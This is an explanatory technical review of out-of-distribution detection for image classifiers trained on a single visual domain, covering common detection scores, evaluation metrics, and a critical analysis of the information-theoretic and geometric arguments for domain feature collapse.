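# Out-of-distribution detection for image models trained on a single domain

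## What the detector has to do, and what makes a training set single-domain

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when an input to a trained model belongs to none of the classes the model learned. An ordinary image classifier assigns every picture to one of its classes, even when none of them fits. A detector works alongside the classifier and flags those pictures.

*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) and *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) both use a colon tissue classifier as a test case. The images are small tiles from stained tissue slides and cover nine tissue types. Both papers train a network on six of the types and withhold the other three. Suppose the network then receives three unfamiliar images: a handwritten digit, a chest X-ray, and a tile of a withheld tissue type.

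All three are OOD inputs because their true classes are outside the six known types. New tiles of those six types are in-distribution (ID) inputs, which the detector should accept. The withheld tissue is an in-domain OOD input because it belongs to a new class but is the same kind of picture as the training data. The digit and the X-ray are out-of-domain OOD inputs because they are different kinds of pictures from the training data.

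A pathology classifier seems unlikely to receive an image of a digit, but Yang and colleagues argue that mistakes in data pipelines make unrelated inputs plausible. For example, a mislabelled file could send the classifier a chest X-ray. They cite no incident of this kind. Unknown tissue types can reach the classifier without any such mistake, so a detector that catches only misrouted images would miss the more ordinary danger.

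### Where a domain begins and ends

A training set is single-domain when all its classes share one visual context, such as one sensor, style or subject. Every colon tile, for example, has the pink and purple of the stain and the grain of the microscope image. These domain features identify an image as a tissue slide but don't help distinguish tissue types, which differ in class features such as the shape and packing of the cells. In the notation of the 2025 paper, a function $f_d$ assigns each image to a domain, and $f_d(x)$ has the same value for every image $x$ in a single-domain training set.

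The eight training sets in the 2026 paper show how loosely the word "context" can apply. Four each come from a uniform imaging set-up: colon tiles, kidney tissue under a microscope, Sentinel-2 satellite images and greyscale catalogue pictures of clothing. In each of the other four, the images share only a subject (food, rocks, yoga poses or household waste), and several of these sets consist of photographs from the web.

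The usual benchmarks for OOD detection draw their classes from many settings. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, including airplanes, birds and trucks, and the standard version of ImageNet has a thousand classes. In such sets, features of the setting often help to identify the class. A sky background, for instance, helps to distinguish an airplane from a truck, so training on labels can lead the model to preserve it. Yang and colleagues put the number of domain features in these sets at roughly zero. That seems too strong for CIFAR-10, because its images are all colour photographs of objects, unlike scanned digits, and so share a domain to some degree. The difference between these benchmarks and a single-domain set is therefore one of degree.

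Domains can also contain narrower domains, as animals include mammals and mammals include cats, and the wider the domain, the fewer features all its members share. Whoever sets up a test therefore chooses the boundary. The chest X-ray is outside the domain if the domain is stained colon tissue, but it is an in-domain OOD input if the domain is medical images. A dataset's images also don't always fit the domain its name suggests. The rock collection in both papers mixes close-ups of stone with rock formations in the landscape, and its marble class includes what looks like a kitchen countertop.

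The domain boundary can't be too narrow, because both kinds of OOD input are new classes and the 2025 paper assumes that no known class appears outside the domain. A boundary such as "colon slides from this scanner" would break that assumption, since another hospital's scanner produces images of the same six tissue types.

Those pictures belong to a different research problem, single-domain generalisation, in which a developer trains on one domain and wants correct classifications in others. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) treats generalisation as a response to covariate shift, where the inputs look different but the relation between picture and label stays the same. It treats detection as a response to semantic shift, where new classes appear. The paper applies the term OOD to both shifts, but detection benchmarks mostly reserve it for new classes.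 In *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark suite, a blurred photograph of a dog is still ID because "dog" is one of the classes.

Yang and colleagues blur this distinction when they include satellite systems with degrading sensors among the practical cases for their detector. A forest seen through a worn sensor is still a forest, so by their own definition it is not an OOD input, and the model should classify it correctly. Detecting OOD inputs and classifying correctly despite such changes may even conflict. A network whose features held no information about scanner or stain would work well at the second hospital, but those features would also hold less evidence that a chest X-ray is not a tissue slide.

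### From picture to score

Most detectors need no change to the classifier. They compute a post-hoc score, which is taken from the trained network and ranks inputs by how unfamiliar they look. Detectors differ in which part of the network they use to compute the score.

A picture $x$ passes through many layers. The last layer but one, the penultimate layer, outputs a list of numbers called the feature vector, $z$. In ResNet-50, a common image network, the list has 2,048 entries. The final layer holds a weight vector $w_c$ and a constant $b_c$ for each class $c$, and produces one number per class, the logit:

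$$\ell_c = w_c^\top z + b_c$$

The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, which serve as class probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{\ell_c}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

Training on labels raises the probability of the correct class. The probabilities of the known classes always add up to one, so no probability is left for "none of these".

The detector flags an input when its score $S(x)$ reaches a threshold $\lambda$. In the formulas below, a higher score means a less familiar input, though the original papers often use the opposite sign.

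The oldest of the scores is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed as a baseline:

$$S_{\text{MSP}} = 1 - \max_c p_c$$

A detector can treat an input as unfamiliar when the classifier gives even its most probable class a low probability. This probability is a poor guide to confidence, but the detector only needs it to rank unfamiliar inputs below familiar ones. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the top class received an average probability of 91%. Most of the noise still ranked below real digits, which received even higher probabilities.

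Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, replaced the softmax with the energy:

$$S_{\text{energy}} = -\log \sum_c e^{\ell_c}$$

An input looks unfamiliar when its logits are small overall. Adding the same amount to every logit lowers the energy by that amount but leaves the softmax unchanged, so the energy reflects the overall size of the logits and the softmax does not. In one example from the paper, a CIFAR-10 image and a photographed house number had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, which barely distinguish them, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

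The next two scores bypass the logits and measure distances between feature vectors. For the Mahalanobis distance, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each training class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how features scatter around their class means:

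$$S_{\text{Maha}} = \min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c)$$

An input looks unfamiliar when it lies far from every class mean, and a step counts for more in a direction in which the training features vary little. The formula treats each class as a Gaussian cloud, and all the clouds as having the same shape. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested features for normality and found that they failed. Their alternative makes no assumption about shape. It scales every feature vector to length one and measures the distance to the $k$-th closest training example $z_{(k)}$:

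$$S_{\text{kNN}} = \left\lVert \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert} - z_{(k)} \right\rVert$$

An input looks unfamiliar when few training images lie near it. Sun and colleagues used $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10 and $k = 200$ for the hundred-class CIFAR-100.

ReAct is a correction to the features and needs another score on top of it. Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, cut every entry of the feature vector at a ceiling $t$ and recompute the logits:

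$$\bar z_i = \min(z_i,\, t), \qquad \bar\ell_c = w_c^\top \bar z + b_c$$

Capping the activations prevents unusually strong ones from inflating the logits of an OOD input. The cap is a percentile of the activations on ID data, such as the 90th. The energy of the resulting logits can serve as the final score.

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines features and logits. It first finds the main directions along which the training features vary, then measures the length of whatever part of $z$ falls outside them. With $R$ as the projection onto those remaining directions, $o$ as a fixed origin and $\alpha$ as a scaling constant set on the training data, the score ranks inputs by

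$$S_{\text{ViM}} = \alpha \lVert R(z-o)\rVert - \log \sum_c e^{\ell_c}$$

An input looks unfamiliar when its features point where training features rarely do, or when its logits are small.

### Measuring a detector

Detection is a yes-or-no test, and in both metrics below, OOD is the positive class. A false positive is therefore an ID image that the detector flags as OOD.

FPR@95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold is just low enough to catch 95% of the OOD inputs. In a test with 20 OOD images and 10 ID images, suppose 18 of the OOD images score 0.9, one scores 0.5 and one scores 0.1, while seven of the ID images score 0.2 and three score 0.6. Catching 19 of the 20 OOD images requires a threshold of 0.5, which also flags the three ID images that score 0.6, so FPR@95 is 30%.

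AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random ID input. The example has 200 pairs of one OOD and one ID picture, and the OOD picture scores higher in 187 of them, so AUROC is 93.5%. A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 50% and an FPR@95 of 95%.

The two metrics can respond quite differently to the same change. If the OOD picture at 0.5 had scored 0.9, FPR@95 would have dropped from 30% to zero, while AUROC would have risen only slightly, to 95%. FPR@95 depends heavily on the few OOD inputs that are hardest to detect. It is also more useful as a research measure than as a prediction of false alarms in use, because a developer who does not know what OOD inputs will arrive has to set the threshold on ID data alone.

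In older papers, Liu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues treat ID as the positive class, so their "FPR95" is the share of OOD inputs the detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of ID inputs. With the original scores above, it would be 10% instead of 30%. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

With CIFAR-10 as the training set, the choice of score makes little difference for distant inputs. Zhang and colleagues tested all six against digits, house numbers, textures and scenes, and the average AUROC ranged only from 89.7% for Mahalanobis to 93.5% for ViM. The choice matters more on harder tests. With ImageNet as the training set and similar-looking new classes as OOD, ReAct reached 77.4% and Mahalanobis 55.4%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Zhang and colleagues found no score that was best on every test.

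### Two opposite failures

All the scores so far use a network trained on the training set's labels. The alternative is to use pretrained features, which come from a network already trained on much broader data. The Rochester group uses a small version of DINOv2, an image model that Meta trained without class labels on a large and varied collection of pictures. The group keeps the model frozen, without adjusting its weights to tissue slides. The nearest-neighbour score works on pretrained features as it does on any others.

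The 2025 paper reports FPR@95, in per cent, for the colon classifier, a ResNet-50, on all three unfamiliar inputs. Lower is better. The results do not include ViM.

| Score | Unseen tissue | Chest X-ray | Handwritten digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 59.1 | 3.3 | 38.2 |
| Energy | 61.0 | 3.1 | 41.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 40.8 | 16.7 | 27.7 |
| Nearest neighbour | 40.0 | 12.4 | 26.7 |
| ReAct | 39.0 | 41.0 | 45.7 |
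| Nearest neighbour on frozen DINOv2 features | 67.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

A classifier trained on labels may discard the features that all its training images share, which Yang and colleagues call domain feature collapse. It may then miss inputs that a person would immediately reject. A detector built without labels may instead rely too heavily on those shared features and fail to distinguish a new tissue type from the tissue in its training set.

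The last row fits the second description closely, but the label-trained rows fit the first less well. MSP and energy detect the X-ray almost perfectly but do poorly on the digit, while ReAct does worse on both than on the unseen tissue. On foreign textures, which the table leaves out, MSP had an FPR@95 of 96.1%, no better than guessing. The paper's abstract gives the failure on digits as 53%, but its detailed results give 38.2% for MSP on digits, and 53.0% is the MSP average over all eight foreign image sets. These results do show a failure, but its size depends a good deal on the score and the foreign image.

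## Why a classifier may discard the features all its images share

The features that all colon tiles share don't help with any label, so a network can learn to tell the tissues apart without encoding that its images are tissue slides. Yang and colleagues (2025) turn this observation into a theorem and conclude that supervised training on a single domain inevitably removes domain features from the network's representation. The theorem holds under its assumptions, but it describes an idealised form of training and covers only images like those in the training set. It doesn't cover digits or X-rays, so applying it to the colon results needs separate support.

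### Measuring what a representation keeps

The argument uses information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy of a variable $y$ is

$$H(y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit and a constant has an entropy of zero. The conditional entropy $H(y\mid x)$ is the uncertainty about $y$ that remains for someone who knows $x$. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

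$$I(x;y) = H(y) - H(y\mid x)$$

It is zero when $x$ and $y$ are independent. All these quantities depend on a probability distribution, so the same network can have different mutual information on different collections of images.

A representation $z$ of an image $x$ is anything the network computes from it, such as the feature vector. It is sufficient for the label $y$ if $I(x;y\mid z)=0$, or equivalently $I(z;y)=I(x;y)$, which means that the image provides no information about the label beyond what $z$ provides. The image itself is sufficient, but it also contains information irrelevant to the label. A minimal sufficient statistic is a sufficient representation that can be computed from any other sufficient representation, so it contains only the information needed to predict the label.

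Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced the information bottleneck in 1999 as a way to trade brevity against usefulness. In the form that Yang and colleagues use, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = I(x;z) - \beta\, I(z;y)$$

The loss increases with the amount of information $z$ contains about the image and decreases with the amount it contains about the label, and $\beta$ sets the relative weight of the two. Yang and colleagues treat ordinary supervised training as a variation on this loss.

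### The theorem and its proof

Suppose an image consists of domain features $x_d$ and class features $x_y$, and that the two are independent. Within the training set the class features alone determine the label, and every image has the same domain label. The theorem states that any sufficient representation which minimises $\mathcal{L}$ satisfies

$$I(x_d;z)=0$$

The proof has four steps:

1. The network computes $z$ from $x$ without randomness, so $H(z\mid x)=0$ and $I(x;z)=H(z)$. The loss becomes $H(z)-\beta I(z;y)$.
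2. Sufficiency fixes $I(z;y)$ at $I(x;y)$, the same number for every sufficient representation. Only $H(z)$ still varies, so the loss ranks sufficient representations by their entropy.
3. $H(z)$ cannot fall below $I(z;y)$. A representation that records the label and nothing else reaches this floor.
4. At the floor, $H(z\mid y)=H(z)-I(z;y)=0$, so the label determines $z$. The label is independent of the domain features, and therefore $z$ is too.

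A small example shows the drawback of keeping a domain feature. Let the label be one fair bit, and let the stain be pale or dark with equal probability, independently of the label. Both shades belong to the tissue domain.

| What $z$ records | $H(z)$ | $I(z;y)$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | $0$ |
| Class bit | 1 | 1 | $1-\beta$ |
| Stain bit | 1 | 0 | $1$ |
| Both bits | 2 | 1 | $2-\beta$ |

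Recording the stain as well as the class adds one bit of entropy but no information about the label, so it raises the loss by one for any value of $\beta$. The sufficiency requirement matters because, if $\beta$ is below one, the representation that records nothing has the lowest loss in the table.

Yang and colleagues use a longer argument for the last step. They sort representations by whether they depend on class features, domain features or both, and they assert that dependence on both implies $I(x_d;z)>0$, which is not always true. For example, a $z$ that records only whether the class bit and the stain bit are equal depends on both bits but is independent of each one alone. The theorem still holds, because the shorter argument in step 4 does not use this claim.

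The paper describes the result as the first formal proof that domain features disappear in this setting. The core of it is older. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, define a nuisance as a variable $n$ that affects the image but is independent of the label, and they prove that every sufficient representation satisfies

$$I(z;n) \le I(z;x) - I(x;y)$$

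Domain features are a nuisance in this sense. When the image determines the label, a minimal sufficient representation has $I(z;x)=I(x;y)$, so the right-hand side is zero and the theorem follows directly. Yang and colleagues cite this work for a different point about generalisation. Their contribution is to apply the idea to single-domain training sets and OOD detection.

The bottleneck discards domain features because its target is the class label. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of loss with a different target, a variable that records whether an input is ID or OOD. Compression then favours features that help detection and removes variation that would only cause false alarms. However, the developer has to assume something about the distribution of OOD inputs, which the label-based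 loss does not require.

### When some domain information survives

Yang and colleagues accept that real networks may not compress fully. To cover partial collapse they use Fano's inequality, a standard result that links missing information to unavoidable error. Take a test set in which half the images are tissue tiles and half come from one foreign domain. Let $d$ record which half an image belongs to, and let $e$ be the error rate of any rule that guesses $d$ from $z$. For two equally likely domains the inequality reduces to

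$$H_b(e) \ge 1 - I(d;z), \qquad H_b(e) = -e\log_2 e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

If $z$ holds no information about the domain, the error is 50%. With 0.1 bits it is at least about 32%, with 0.5 bits at least about 11%, and with 0.9 bits, out of a possible 1, at least 1.3%. So when $z$ holds little information about the domain, no score can make detection reliable.

The inequality also gives a lower bound on $I(d;z)$ when a detector achieves a low error, because the representation must contain enough information to make that error possible. The same bound holds for $I(x_d;z)$, since the domain features determine $d$. Poor detection gives no upper bound, because the score may not use all the information in $z$.

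The paper is inconsistent about what poor detection implies for $I(x_d;z)$. Its main theoretical section states that poor performance implies low $I(x_d;z)$, which does not follow. An appendix correctly makes the weaker claim that poor separation implies a low *lower bound* on $I(x_d;z)$. The discussion says that domain information may be large even where detection is poor, and that the experiments do not measure $I(x_d;z)$ directly. Yet the conclusion again claims that supervised learning on a single domain inevitably produces $I(x_d;z)=0$.

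The colon results show how much the choice of score matters. On a balanced test with foreign textures, the softmax score misses 5% of the textures and flags 96.1% of the tissue. Its error is about 51%, so Fano's inequality does not guarantee that the representation holds any information about whether an image is tissue or texture. With the same networks and textures, the Mahalanobis distance had an FPR@95 of 13.2%, which gives an error of about 9%. The representation must therefore hold at least 0.56 of the one bit needed to separate tissue from texture perfectly, and the softmax score used almost none of that information.

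For frozen DINOv2 features, the corresponding FPR@95 is 0.0%, which guarantees at least 0.83 bits. Yang and colleagues present such differences as a measure of the information gap between supervised and pretrained features, but these are differences between lower bounds, so the true values could be closer together or further apart. Training a new classifier on the features to separate tissue from textures could narrow the range, since a better detector would raise the bound.

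### Images the theorem does not cover

The Fano calculation needs a test set that contains foreign images, whereas the theorem's mutual information is an average over the training distribution, which contains none. The paper writes both quantities as $I(x_d;z)$, although they can differ completely for the same network.

If every training tile had exactly the same stain, $x_d$ would be constant and $I(x_d;z)$ would be zero for every representation, including the raw pixels and the frozen DINOv2 features, so a value of zero would not show whether the network had discarded the stain. Yang and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that all their variables have non-zero entropy, although the domain label in the theorem is constant. The theorem is therefore informative only for domain features that vary somewhat within the domain, such as the shade of the stain.

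Even for those features, it does not settle how the network responds to values it never saw. Return to the example with one class bit, and let $x_d$ be the amount of stain: 1 for pale tiles, 2 for dark ones and 0 for an unstained picture such as a digit. Compare two representations, with $x_y$ equal to 0 or 1:

$$g(x) = x_y, \qquad h(x) = x_y + 10\max(0,\,1-x_d)$$

On every training image, the second term of $h$ is zero, so $g$ and $h$ have identical outputs. Both are sufficient, have an entropy of one bit, and satisfy $I(x_d;z)=0$. On an unstained picture, $g$ still gives 0 or 1, so no score computed from its output could detect the picture. But $h$ gives 10 or 11, at least 9 away from any training value, so a simple distance check would detect it. The extra term in $h$ is a single rectified linear unit (ReLU), the most common building block of image networks.

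The theorem applies equally to both networks, yet one of them detects the new domain perfectly. Predicting a failure therefore requires the further premise that a network that ignores a feature across its training values will also ignore it elsewhere. This may often be roughly true. For example, weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, would remove the extra term in $h$ because that term does not improve accuracy on the training set. But the premise is a claim about how networks extrapolate. It does not follow from the definition of a minimal sufficient statistic, so it needs support from experiments or a theory of training.

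Measurements in the group's 2026 paper suggest that the premise holds only in part. Yang and colleagues took the part of each feature vector that lies outside the main directions of variation in the training features, and compared its size for ID and OOD inputs. They used eight training sets with five splits each, withholding different classes in each split. With ordinary label training, the average size was larger for OOD inputs in 38 of the 40 splits. The networks therefore do respond to OOD inputs in directions they hardly use for ID inputs, as $h$ does. The two distributions can still overlap heavily, so a higher average does not guarantee detection, but a completely insensitive network would not produce this pattern. Yang and colleagues also use softer wording in the later paper, where they write that training "tends to attenuate" the domain features.

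### Whether trained networks compress at all

The theorem also assumes that training minimises the bottleneck loss, but the colon classifier was trained with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Cross-entropy does not penalise extra information, so in the example above, a network that records both bits can predict the label as well as one that records only the class bit. Achille and Soatto write the bottleneck loss as cross-entropy plus a penalty on $I(z;x)$. Ordinary training leaves out this penalty, so any pressure to compress must have another source. They argue that it comes from noise in training, narrow layers and regularisation.

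Yang and colleagues accept that compression may be imperfect but maintain that some always occurs. For this they cite a 2017 paper by Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, whose findings other researchers have since disputed. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tracked small networks through training and reported two phases. In the fitting phase, the layers gained information about both the input and the label. In the longer compression phase that followed, they lost information about the input.

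Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, repeated the experiment with the original code. The network had twelve binary inputs and used the tanh activation function, which flattens out at −1 and 1. To estimate mutual information, they divided the output range of each unit into 30 bins and treated outputs in the same bin as equal. The compression phase appeared as reported, but it disappeared from the layers where they replaced tanh with ReLU, which has no upper limit. Larger networks trained on handwritten digits showed the same contrast under a different estimator.

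They attribute this to the weights growing during training, which pushes tanh units towards their two extremes. Most outputs then land in the outermost bins, and the estimate of mutual information falls. Without binning, the mutual information between input and layer does not fall this way. It is generally infinite in a deterministic network with continuous values, because arbitrarily fine differences in the output can encode the input. The estimate is finite because of the bins, which are part of the measurement rather than the network.

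Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) reached a similar diagnosis in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*. They added a little random noise to every hidden unit, which makes mutual information finite and meaningful, and built an estimator with proven error bounds. Small amounts of noise barely affected accuracy, and a digit classifier made about 50 validation errors with or without it. In some of the noisy networks, mutual information fell during training as images of the same class gathered into tighter clusters and the noise made images within a cluster hard to tell apart. The team also found such clusters in ordinary networks and concluded that the earlier binned curves had measured clustering.

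*Information Bottleneck* (2021) recounts a sharp public exchange during the review of the 2018 paper, in which a response accused Saxe and colleagues of not knowing how to estimate mutual information. The 2021 paper itself analyses networks with rounded values, which makes exact calculation possible. Using an estimator that adapts its bins to the network, *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found compression in some ReLU runs but not in others, and an average over 50 random starting points showed no distinct phases. It also found compression with several activation functions that do not saturate, so saturation cannot be the whole explanation for compression.

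One result described in *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) favours Yang and colleagues. ReLU networks trained on handwritten digits showed no compression under plain cross-entropy, but did when the researchers added weight decay. The colon classifier was trained with weight decay, which makes compression more plausible there, but neither Rochester paper measures in bits how much occurred in a ResNet-50.

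Saxe and colleagues themselves ran the experiment closest to the Rochester argument. They trained a linear network on 100 inputs, of which 30 affected the target and 70 were irrelevant. The network's information about the input as a whole showed no compression phase. Its information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell, while it was still learning from the other 30. So a network can lose task-irrelevant information even when its total information grows, which is the kind of loss that domain feature collapse requires.

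The parallel is imperfect because the irrelevant inputs in that experiment varied at random between examples, so a network that relied on them made mistakes, which training corrected. A feature that is the same in every training image causes no such mistakes. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a classifier discards domain features that vary within the domain, such as the shade of a stain, than that it discards those that hardly vary, such as the presence of a stain. The features that hardly vary are probably more important for detecting that a digit shown to a tissue classifier is out of distribution.

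### Earlier versions of the idea

Several groups had described classifiers that ignore too much before the Rochester papers appeared. The 2025 paper cites none of the three discussed here.

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) studied networks that can be run backwards, from output to image. Some entries of the final output were the logits, and the rest played no part in classification. They combined the logits of one image with the remaining entries of another and ran the network in reverse. The result looked like the second image, but the classifier gave it exactly the class probabilities of the first. This worked on handwritten digits and on ImageNet, with all thousand probabilities unchanged. A related attack had the same effect on an ordinary ResNet-152.

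Jacobsen and colleagues also blame cross-entropy, which gives a network no reason to use every feature relevant to the class once a few suffice. Their case is more severe than domain feature collapse because the classifier ignored content that does distinguish its classes. It is also milder because their network is invertible and therefore loses no information, so the ignored content was still present in the output entries outside the logits. An MSP or energy score would miss that content, but a score computed on the full output might detect it. The same distinction between absent and unused information limits the Fano argument.

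The term "feature collapse" comes from *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020), where it describes a network mapping OOD inputs to the same features as ID inputs. The paper points out that ordinary training doesn't determine how the network treats inputs unlike the training data. In its example, two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are both usually close to zero, and the label depends only on the sign of $x_1$. The best classifier ignores $x_2$, so it gives a confident answer when $x_1=1$ and $x_2=1000$, even though that input is far outside the training data.

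Van Amersfoort and colleagues doubt that such an input should always be flagged. If $x_2$ is a medical measurement, a value of 1000 is a warning that a doctor would want to see. If it is the temperature on a distant planet, the classifier is right to ignore it. No one can tell from the training labels which case applies, so the developer has to decide which changes matter. The example predates the Rochester argument by five years and contains most of it, including the point that features irrelevant to the label can be lost. Van Amersfoort and colleagues are also more cautious, since they claim only that this loss can happen.

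Their remedy was a penalty during training that keeps the network's output sensitive to changes in its input. In a follow-up, *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) tested a related constraint on models that apply a Gaussian process to a network's features. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that becomes less certain far from its data. They trained on CIFAR-10 and used photographed house numbers as OOD inputs. One model without the constraint classified 93.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly but had an AUROC of 49.8%, no better than chance. With the constraint, the AUROC was 95.9%. The constraint may not explain the whole improvement, because the two versions also used different network architectures and a second unconstrained model had an AUROC of 87.6%.

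According to Yang and colleagues, domain feature collapse rarely appears in models trained on varied datasets such as CIFAR-10. The chance-level result shows that features can collapse without a single-domain training set, but it does not refute their claim, because that model's training objective directly rewards collapse and cross-entropy does not. The Rochester account remains distinctive in predicting that, with the same network and loss, detection of foreign images will get worse as the training images become more alike.

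## What the loss looks like in the geometry of the features

Yang and colleagues argued in 2025 that label training removes domain information from a network's features, but information is hard to measure in a network as large as ResNet-50. In 2026 Yang and colleagues restated the idea as a claim about geometry, which is easier to check. They argue that label training on a single domain squeezes the feature vectors into the few directions that separate the classes, so a change of domain hardly moves the features. They call this domain-sensitivity collapse. They found this squeezing on most of their datasets, but detection is not generally worse on the datasets where it is strongest.

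### Splitting the variation in the features

A covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how much the feature vectors vary in each direction. With $C$ training classes it is the sum of a between-class part and a within-class part:

$$\Sigma_b=\sum_c p_c(\mu_c-\mu)(\mu_c-\mu)^\top, \qquad \Sigma_w=\sum_c p_c\,\mathbb{E}\left[(z-\mu_c)(z-\mu_c)^\top \mid y=c\right]$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of images in class $c$, $\mu_c$ is the mean feature vector of that class and $\mu$ is the overall mean. $\Sigma_b$ measures the spread of the class means around $\mu$, and $\Sigma_w$ measures the spread of images around their own class mean.

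The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it covers. For $\Sigma_b$ it is at most $C-1$, because the weighted deviations of the class means cancel out:

$$\sum_c p_c(\mu_c-\mu)=0$$

Each class mean's deviation from the overall mean is determined by the deviations of the others. With two classes, the means lie on a line through the overall mean, and with three they lie in a plane that contains it. If a network is trained on colon images of six tissue types, its class means vary along at most five independent directions in the 2,048-dimensional feature space. If training also removes the scatter within classes, the features barely vary in the other directions.

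Ordinary rank counts a direction in full even if the features barely vary along it. Effective rank gives such directions less weight. The eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ are the variances along its principal directions, and dividing each by their sum gives shares $q_i$. The effective rank is

$$r_{\text{eff}}=\exp\left(-\sum_i q_i\ln q_i\right)$$

Two directions with equal shares have an effective rank of 2. With shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.325 and the effective rank is $e^{0.325}\approx 1.38$.

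### Why training may remove unused directions

Yang and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a linear model small enough to solve by hand. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the image is $x=ya+s$, where $a$ is the direction that carries the class and $s$ is everything else in the image. The network computes features $z=Ax$ and classifies by the sign of $w^\top z$. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+e^{-y\,w^\top A x}\right)\right]+\frac{\gamma}{2}\left(\lVert w\rVert^2+\lVert A\rVert_F^2\right)$$

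The second term is weight decay, and $\lVert A\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $A$. Now split $s$ into a part $s_a$ along $a$ and a part $s_\perp$ at right angles to it. Since $y^2=1$,

$$y\,w^\top A x = w^\top A(a+y s_a) + y\,w^\top A s_\perp$$

Only the last term uses directions other than $a$. Suppose that $s_\perp$ averages zero whatever the values of $y$ and $s_a$. The last term then adds zero-mean noise to the first, which cannot lower the average logistic loss because that loss is convex. Deleting the part of $A$ that responds to $s_\perp$ therefore never increases the average loss, and it reduces the weight-decay penalty, so at the optimum $A$ responds only to $a$. If an input $x$ is shifted out of distribution by some $\delta$ at right angles to $a$, its features do not change, because $A(x+\delta)=Ax$.

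The paper assumes only that $s$ is independent of the label, which is not enough to ensure that the network discards $s$. Suppose that uneven lighting changes the brightness of both the cells and the empty background of a slide. The background brightness doesn't indicate the tissue type by itself, but a network can use it to correct the brightness of the cells, so keeping the feature direction for background brightness can help it classify the tissue.

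The linear model supplies the premise about extrapolation that the information theorem lacked. A linear map that ignores a direction on the training images ignores it everywhere. A network with rectified linear units may still respond to it on other images, so the result doesn't automatically extend to such networks. For deep networks, Yang and colleagues point to several tendencies that could have the same effect. For example, random colour changes during training train a network to ignore style, and a final layer with only $C$ weight vectors gives little training signal to directions it doesn't use. Both are just as common in training on CIFAR-10, so they don't explain why a single domain should be special.

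### When the scores stop responding

The next step is to show that collapsed features defeat the usual scores. Yang and colleagues define the class subspace as the span of the main directions of variation, roughly $C-1$ of them, and split each feature vector into a part inside it and a part outside it, $z=z_\parallel+z_\perp$. Their bounds rest on two conditions:

- Inside the class subspace, OOD features lie close to ID features, at an average distance of at most $\varepsilon$.
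- Outside it, both kinds of input have little energy, meaning that the mean of $\lVert z_\perp\rVert^2$ is at most $\tau^2$.

They measure the difference between ID and OOD scores by the Wasserstein distance $W_1$, the smallest average shift that turns one set of scores into the other. For the nearest-neighbour distance, the published bound amounts to $W_1\le\varepsilon+4\tau^2$. The last term is wrong. Suppose that all ID features sit at one point and all OOD features sit 0.1 away from it, outside the class subspace. Then $\varepsilon=0$ and $\tau=0.1$, so the bound allows a difference of 0.04, but the scores differ by 0.1. The triangle inequality gives a correct version:

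$$W_1\le\varepsilon+2\tau$$

More seriously, the bound can explain why a score changes little, but it cannot show that detection fails. In the same example, every OOD input scores 0.1 and every ID input scores 0, so detection is perfect even though $W_1$ is small. AUROC and FPR@95 depend only on how the scores rank the inputs, so a small gap between ID and OOD scores matters only if ID scores vary by a similar amount. The bound does not cover that variation.

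The scores also lose sensitivity for different reasons. The nearest-neighbour distance does so because variation inside the class subspace masks a small shift outside it. If an input is already 0.5 from its neighbour inside the subspace, a shift of 0.1 outside it raises the total distance only to 0.51.

The Mahalanobis distance should work better because it divides by the variance in each direction, which magnifies shifts in directions where ID features hardly vary. Implementations often add a small constant $\kappa$ to every variance to avoid dividing by zero, which limits the magnification. A shift of 0.1 then contributes at most $0.01/\kappa$ to the score, which is 1 for $\kappa=0.01$ and 100 for $\kappa=0.0001$. Yang and colleagues' conclusion that Mahalanobis also fails therefore follows only if $\kappa$ is large compared with the squared shift. ViM measures the length of the outside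 part directly, so it fails only when that length is about the same for ID and OOD inputs.

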